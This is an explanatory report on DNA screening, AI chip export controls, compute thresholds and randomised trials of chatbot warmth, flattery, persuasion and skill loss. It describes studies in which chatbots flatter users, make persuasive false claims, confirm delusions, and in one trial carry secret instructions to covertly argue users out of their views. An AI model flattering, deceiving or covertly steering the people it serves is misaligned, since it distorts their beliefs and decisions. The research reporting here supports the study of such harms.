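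NTI wants Congress to close the gap by merging two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one that would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A statute would also last longer than NSTM-6, which is executive policy that a later president can revise. NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding.

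Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has broader reservations, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*. Gronvall points out that the policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, although biologists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. It also covers newly sold benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back but don't have to. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

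Gronvall's objections are to how much of the problem screening can solve, not to screening itself, and the distribution of suppliers across countries supports them. If every American supplier complied perfectly, screening would cover a quarter of the world's gene-length suppliers, well below the steep part of IFP's curve. Adding every supplier in the European Union and China brings the total to 69%. Reaching 80% requires either more countries or voluntary screening elsewhere, and is practically impossible without China.

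The United States has some influence over foreign DNA suppliers because its researchers buy from them. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to the American market to spread screening more readily than diplomacy would. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules. One German company is weak evidence for a worldwide effect, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would work better under a law that covered every American buyer.

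### Chips that cross borders

Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, to limit the computing power those countries can use to train and run powerful AI. Only a handful of companies design and make these chips, so their supply looks easier to control than that of DNA.

Many AI chips get past the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained to Tavenner why smuggling is easy. American companies design the chips, but factories abroad make them, beyond the reach of American police. A chip may then pass through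 a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and by then the chokepoint that existed at the factory is gone.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to model the smuggling that hasn't been discovered. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. The true total is twice the known figure if investigators have found half of all smuggled chips, but ten times that figure if they have found a tenth, and nobody can tell from the known cases which is closer.

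But leaks matter less for chips than for DNA. One successful order of the right DNA could be enough for an attacker, whereas a hundred smuggled chips are of little use to someone who needs tens of thousands. A control that stops half the smuggled chips still halves the computing power that gets through. Feldgoise describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings, since stopping every shipment would be impossible.

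CSET's researchers assessed five ways to locate chips and so find diverted ones: in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and electronic location. Only in-person inspections and one electronic method, ping-based verification, met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Ping-based verification times a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply takes 10 milliseconds over such a cable is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

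The researchers then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This ranking is robust, as far as a simulation can show, and it favours using pings for routine checks and inspections for following up suspicious cases. It doesn't show how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs and deter some of them, but says that nobody can know how many.

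American law doesn't yet require such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some way of verifying their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but CSET's assessment makes it easy to believe.

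The act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. The House has passed its version of that bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November senators were considering whether to add the act and two other chip-security bills. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December and found weaknesses in the version of the act that a House committee had approved in March. That version required only "periodic" inspections, so a company might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived, and it gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the basic requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about surprise inspections is sound, and nuclear inspectors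 rely on short notice for the same reason.

### Thresholds for training compute

Governments can also use the amount of computation done on chips to decide which AI models need attention. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³, or 9×10²⁵ operations. That is just under 10²⁶, the level at which California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts to apply. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

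A compute threshold is appealing because a company can calculate whether a model will cross it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. It also exempts small developers. But it works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new standards of performance. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to fast progress in algorithms, the methods by which a model learns from its data. A 10²⁶ threshold by itself would therefore miss some of the strongest AI models.

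In Kaplan's figures, capability also rises without any improvement in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. These differences in capability come largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Comparisons between the companies are rough because they measured prediction on different data and tested their models under different settings.

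*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Kaplan objects that such a limit, used alone, could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would prefer to combine several tests of the finished model, including how well it can evade monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors, and to give independent evaluators access to check. These rules would cover conduct and capability inside a few companies and have little to do with chips.

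According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. Companies rarely ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals, which makes the warning more credible. McCandlish also admitted that companies usually keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute for some time, and regulators who can't inspect a company's records would also have to guess.

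Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets log 10 / log *g* years of that decline. This is about two years if the compute needed falls threefold annually, and one year if it falls tenfold. The earlier example of GPT-3 fits the slower rate, since another company sold the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later, although cheaper hardware and competition will have contributed to the fall in price. Each cut also extends the rules to more developers, including some whose models pose little danger.

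Smuggling further weakens the controls on AI chips. A modern chip might do 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 such chips for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips are of different kinds and spread among many buyers, but if they were all of this kind and in one place, they would be enough for about 14 of the larger runs at once. A group that needed only 3,200 chips could hide far more easily than one that needed ten times as many.

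People disagree about how bad this is for international agreements on AI. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with a worry that agreements which rely on monitoring large computing clusters would now miss dangerous work on smaller ones. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3×10²⁶ and that better methods have since cut the requirement by about two-thirds, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but the reasoning is right. Better algorithms also help those who train the largest models, so frontier training can still require large amounts of computing even as the amount needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival at the frontier for years and still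 fail to keep last year's abilities from spreading.

### Where physical control stops helping

Of these controls, nuclear safeguards have lasted best, because nobody has found a cheap way to make plutonium. DNA screening comes next. It works because the order itself describes the product, which should remain true as long as people buy DNA from suppliers. The main threats to it are benchtop machines and suppliers that no law yet covers, and legislation could reduce both. Chip export controls are leakier, but few factories make the chips and large quantities still matter. Compute thresholds erode fastest because developers keep learning to use less compute.

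Even if export controls kept every advanced chip where the US government wanted it, they would have almost no effect on dependence or epistemic degradation. The controls determine which countries get chips, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use theirs lawfully, in data centres that no one is trying to cut off. A location check would confirm that those chips were where they were allowed to be. Training thresholds apply to models before or during training, but people are already talking to models that finished training months ago.

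The quantities are also very different. If a user gets ten 500-token replies a day from the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a year of replies takes about 1.8×10¹⁸ operations, at about two operations per parameter for each token. That is a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train the model, or a little over an hour's work for one chip at the speed assumed above. The figure could be many times higher if the model rereads long conversations and the chip runs less efficiently, but it would still be tiny. A year of chatbot use during which someone slowly stops calling their friends might take less computing time than an afternoon of drug-discovery work.

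Providers need enormous numbers of chips to serve a billion such users, so a government could in principle make chips scarce enough that people talked to chatbots less. But providers would then ration access by price or waiting time, regardless of whether a conversation was making someone lonelier or teaching them algebra. The heaviest users might well be the last to stop using them. Limits on training could prevent more future harm if larger models turned out to be more habit-forming, but they would not change existing models.

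Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This comes nearest to a physical control over everyday use, because a government could attach conditions to the licence about how a chatbot treats its users. The government would still have to know which conditions to write, since a limit on flattery would not help someone who is losing a skill.

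## Experiments on people who use chatbots

A government that attached conditions to a chip licence would need to know which chatbot features cause harm. Randomised controlled trials can help identify them, and since early 2025 researchers have run such trials on warmth, flattery, ready-made answers and hidden political instructions. Researchers report many of the results in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves the median person to about the 58th percentile, and most of the effects that lasted for weeks are no bigger than that.

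### Warmth and attachment

The most detailed experiment on emotional dependence covers 3,534 British adults in two trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the warmth of a chatbot built on Meta's Llama 3.1. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, and added it to those numbers to make the model's replies more relationship-seeking. Such replies contain jokes, personal disclosures, claims to experiences the model can't have had and expressions of interest in the user. The five settings ranged from the coldest, with the vector subtracted at full strength, to the warmest, with it added at full strength. Between them were a half-strength version in each direction and the unaltered model. In a test with 297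 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose steadily with the setting, and its replies stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

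In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, partly because people with a cold version had come to like it more. Attachment, by contrast, grew. Sadness when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones, though much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

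If chatbots make people want them more while liking them less, the effect is mild. Kirk and colleagues grouped people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because chance alone would put about a quarter of people in each of the four groups. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional topics. These are trends in ratings over four weeks, not diagnoses. The researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Some 44% did, but the warm versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

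People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version of the chatbot, but this boost shrank over the month. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any effect of warmth on emotional health over a month is probably tiny. Loneliness and social contact showed no detectable difference. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people who had only one conversation, which suggests that they missed a benefit more than that they were harmed. But people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and neither trial had a group that used no chatbot.

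The dose-response curve matters most for regulation because appeal and attachment both peaked at the half-strength warm setting, and the warmest version put people off. A rule that forced a company to tone down an effusive chatbot could therefore make it more habit-forming. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The median 2025 model was about as warm as a setting of 0.28, a little below the peak at 0.5. At that level, attachment should rise if the chatbot becomes slightly warmer and fall if it becomes less warm.

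An earlier trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or to speak to a neutral or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use instead of resulting from it. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial also provides little evidence about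 people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

In the randomised part of that trial, people who spoke to the chatbot were less dependent on it than people who typed, at equal daily use. But voice also led people to use the chatbot for longer, about 6 minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with 4 with text. Comparing people at equal use leaves out the effect of this extra time, and the people compared may differ in other ways. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues had no chatbot-free group, so they could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the time of year.

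The two trials also had conflicting results on personal topics, which were associated with less dependence in the MIT trial and more reliance in the British one. Fang and colleagues compared personal prompts with free choice of topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with political debate. This is too little evidence to justify a rule about what people may discuss.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or with word games such as Wordle. After three weeks the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Four weeks later, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62% had kept playing the games. For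 most people, then, three weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't create a compulsion. The word games are a demanding comparison, though, since millions of people already play them daily. The trial also ended with only about 77 people in each group, so it would usually miss an effect smaller than roughly 0.45 standard deviations, and all the effects on wellbeing in the bigger trials were smaller than that.

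Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company at the start were more likely to attribute a mind to the chatbot, and that those who did so reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. The researchers did not randomise how people saw the chatbot, so it may be that people who enjoy it are more inclined to credit it with both a mind and good effects.

### Flattery

A chatbot can be cool in tone and still agree with everything a user says, so researchers need to test flattery separately from tone. The longest trial of flattery, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the design needed to separate the effect of a chatbot's default behavior from the effect of using a chatbot at all. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot,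 or to none. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, because agreement can do damage there.

People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They saw other people just as much, but human company compared less favorably with the chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, people felt better understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average, but with the flattering one the gap was only 0.13. People with the flattering chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The satisfaction result needs repeating because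 the measure was exploratory, though the researchers had registered it in advance. Flattery had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. Because the group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, the weekly measures compare chatbots only with one another.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with weak social ties. If that holds up, Rose's prevention paradox applies, and a provider that protected only its loneliest users would miss most of the people affected.

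Flattery can also change how people handle a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 of them discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the flattering one were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers 9% higher. Ibrahim and colleagues later had 1,099 people discuss a conflict in a single conversation and found that a flattering chatbot made them no more inclined to blame the other person than a neutral one did. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the non-flattering chatbot pushing back.

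The best evidence against a general alarm about flattery comes from a study of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, others after a chat with an ordinary AI model, and others after a chat with a model told to flatter more. Even the ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and became more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The results suggest that flattery doesn't simply push people further the way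 they were leaning, since that would have moved those with opposite leanings further apart.

Extra flattery weakened this effect but didn't reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts that come with it. That would explain why more flattery than they are used to does more harm. It also fits the finding that the advice narrowed the gap between opposed choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often.

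Discounting works only if the answer contains something to learn. A chatbot's answer about share prices can contain information the user lacks, but its answer about a quarrel relies on the user's side of the story. That difference probably explains much of the conflict between these trials. It doesn't explain all of it, because flattery can also do harm when a question has a factual answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default answers made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, much as if someone had shown them only examples that fitted their guess. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment on problem-solving by novices, in which a chatbot with little flattery moved more wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones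 than a highly flattering chatbot did.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A chatbot can also change beliefs by arguing, and AI models now do this better than expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed British policy questions or a charity by text, without being told whether a human or an AI was replying. On the policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than champion debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation by 21p, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

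AI's advantage came largely from volume. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims was closely correlated with how far opinion moved. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

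Such experiments give everyone a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

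Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

In the covert campaign, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. By the fifth week, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen the message, so Velez and colleagues tried to create more openings by adding an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggesting economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Those who encountered it read a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even after allowing for the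 people the campaign missed, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users with more openings for the subject received more than twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other users' did.

The comparison favors the open conversation because people answered the questions straight after it, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. That would still be more than the covert campaign achieved, but by a much smaller margin.

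Users of the covertly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as the other participants used theirs. So a company that tried this would gain little and might lose some customers. Velez and colleagues warn that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and gave it to the chatbot only as text, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also tested one issue that few Americans feel strongly about, and expect smaller effects on more divisive ones.

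A chatbot can shift people's beliefs without arguing for them. In the main British trial, using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points out of 100, though most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. No one had instructed the model to argue for this view, so a search for hidden political instructions would not have caught the influence.

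### Answers, hints and skill

The experiments on skill measure how well people perform after they lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three such experiments. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip problems, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

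| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was (p = 0.24), so the claim that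 AI makes people give up depends mainly on the reading experiment and the flawed first one.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The group without AI had just practised 11 or more problems, while many in the AI group had asked the AI instead. Missed practice and a reluctance to start working again could explain the whole gap, even if nobody lost an established skill. This is still a plausible first step towards deskilling, particularly for beginners, but the experiments didn't follow anyone long enough to show whether they lost skills later.

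How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. The few who had AI but ignored it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may care more about learning.

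Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial of hints by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. High-school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a tutor version that gave hints reduced the loss. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of answer-seekers with hint-users, because the tool's design differed and not just the pupils' attitude. It makes hints the most promising change for people who are trying to learn, though they would reasonably frustrate someone who only wants a task finished, such as an accountant with a spreadsheet due.

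### Which features a provider could change

Providers set a chatbot's defaults, including how warm and flattering it is and whether it gives hints or answers. Whether they would want to change these defaults depends partly on what users prefer, and trials have produced conflicting results. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They chose it because it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, people found an extra-flattering model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results would make sense if users like about as much flattery as they now get. In that case, a provider might gain little by adding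 flattery and lose something by reducing it.

The fading appeal of warmth suggests an easier remedy. Companies commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of short exchanges, when warmth appeals most. Ratings from people who had used a version for a month would show an advantage for warmth of about 4 points, compared with 11 in first impressions. Giving these later ratings more weight in training would reduce the pull towards warmth without anyone having to decide how friendly a chatbot should be. Kirk and colleagues didn't test this, and a company that wants users to become attached could ignore the later ratings.

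Shorter, slower replies would make a chatbot less persuasive, but in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who talked to the restricted AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for how much they had learned. Making many claims can correct a mistaken belief or create one, so a general limit on length would weaken both effects. Since people can't reliably spot the false claims, improving accuracy looks like a better goal than shortening replies.

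In the British trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how much people liked it or to their wellbeing, and made it seem only slightly more like a friend. People felt that warm versions remembered them even when they had no access to earlier conversations. On this evidence, switching off memory would have less effect than reducing warmth. But the chatbot had at most a month of short chats to remember, and the results might be different for a system that had read someone's email for years.

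Hidden instructions are easier for outsiders to check than any of these features, because a covert campaign has to appear in the chatbot's replies. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. Audits would work less well for warmth or flattery, because the right amount may depend on whether the user wants company, advice or help with math.

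### From weeks to years

The longest of these experiments exposed people to a chatbot for about three months, and most lasted a month or less. Their trends can't be extended in a straight line for long. If sadness at the end of conversations kept rising by 1.92 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. The rise must slow down or stop, but four weeks of data can't show when. Persuasion faded within months after a single conversation, but people who talk to the same chatbot every day may encounter the same slant again before the earlier effect has faded. In the covert experiment, the effect didn't visibly build up over eight weeks. This is mildly reassuring about occasional political remarks, but less informative about a chatbot that agrees with its user every day.

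Trials of this size are also very unlikely to detect rare harms. If heavy reliance on a chatbot led to a severe crisis in one user in 10,000 each year, researchers following 2,000 people for four weeks would expect about 0.015 cases and would almost certainly see none. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 cases a year. Ethics committees rightly require researchers to monitor participants and step in when someone is in trouble, which makes such cases even rarer in a trial than in ordinary life.

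A 15-minute experiment on skill can show that adults skip more problems after losing their AI helper, but the more serious worry is about a child who has had one since the age of seven and never practiced solving problems without it. To test that, researchers would have to keep some children away from AI for years. Few parents or schools would agree, and the AI models would change several times before the results came in.

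A trial can miss effects on a whole society because it compares people who live among the same friends, newspapers and schools. If chatbots made everyone's friends a little less patient, or left fewer people checking claims in public, both groups would suffer equally and the trial would find no difference between them. A trial can also miss effects that depend on how many other people use chatbots. Someone who turns to a chatbot for advice still has friends who expect to hear from them, and those friends may persuade them to stay in touch. If the friends had all turned to chatbots as well, they would no longer expect to hear from them. Researchers could get closer to measuring these effects by randomising whole schools or towns instead of individuals, but they would need many of them, including some where people were willing to go without chatbots.

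## Usage records, surveys and studies of skill at work

Providers' records and surveys cover far more people than the trials did, but they have no comparison group. If users slowly became lonelier or less careful about what they believed, researchers couldn't tell from the records whether AI or something else in the users' lives had caused the change.

### How many people, and for what

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Adding these figures makes no sense, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes someone who opened the app once. Google also reports that 63% of Gemini's users speak to it aloud. In the trial by OpenAI and MIT, people who spoke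 to ChatGPT used it for longer than those who typed.

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use chatbots for comfort or company. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed about 2,000 British adults for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. These surveys measure use, not harm. A girl who rehearses an apology to a friend with a chatbot and a girl who has stopped seeing her friends would both count as users.

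### The providers' own counts

Two providers have searched their own conversations for signs of trouble. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI looked for signs of suicidal intent, psychosis, mania and emotional reliance, meaning an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

Anthropic's study had a broader subject. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, or leads the user to judge or act in ways that don't fit their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for such effects, on a scale from none to severe. For example, a conversation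 in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot is rated as having severe potential for "reality distortion".

| What the provider looked for | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | User active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | User active in a given week | 0.15% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | User active in a given week | 0.07% |
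| Severe potential for reality distortion (Anthropic) | Conversation | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis (Anthropic) | Conversation | About 0.3% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief (Anthropic) | Conversation | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values (Anthropic) | Conversation | 0.018% |

These rates are tiny, but they apply to enormous numbers of users and conversations. If 0.15% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users were heavily attached to the chatbot, that would be 1.8 million people. The estimate dates from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so at the time it meant 1.2 million. Over a year, the total would still be 1.8 million if the same people were counted every week, but about 94 million if nobody were counted twice. The lower figure is probably much closer because attachment tends to last, but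 a weekly rate doesn't show how often the same people reappear. Sharma and colleagues similarly calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry severe potential for reality distortion.

None of these counts shows that the chatbot caused the trouble, since some people in any population of that size are suicidal or psychotic.

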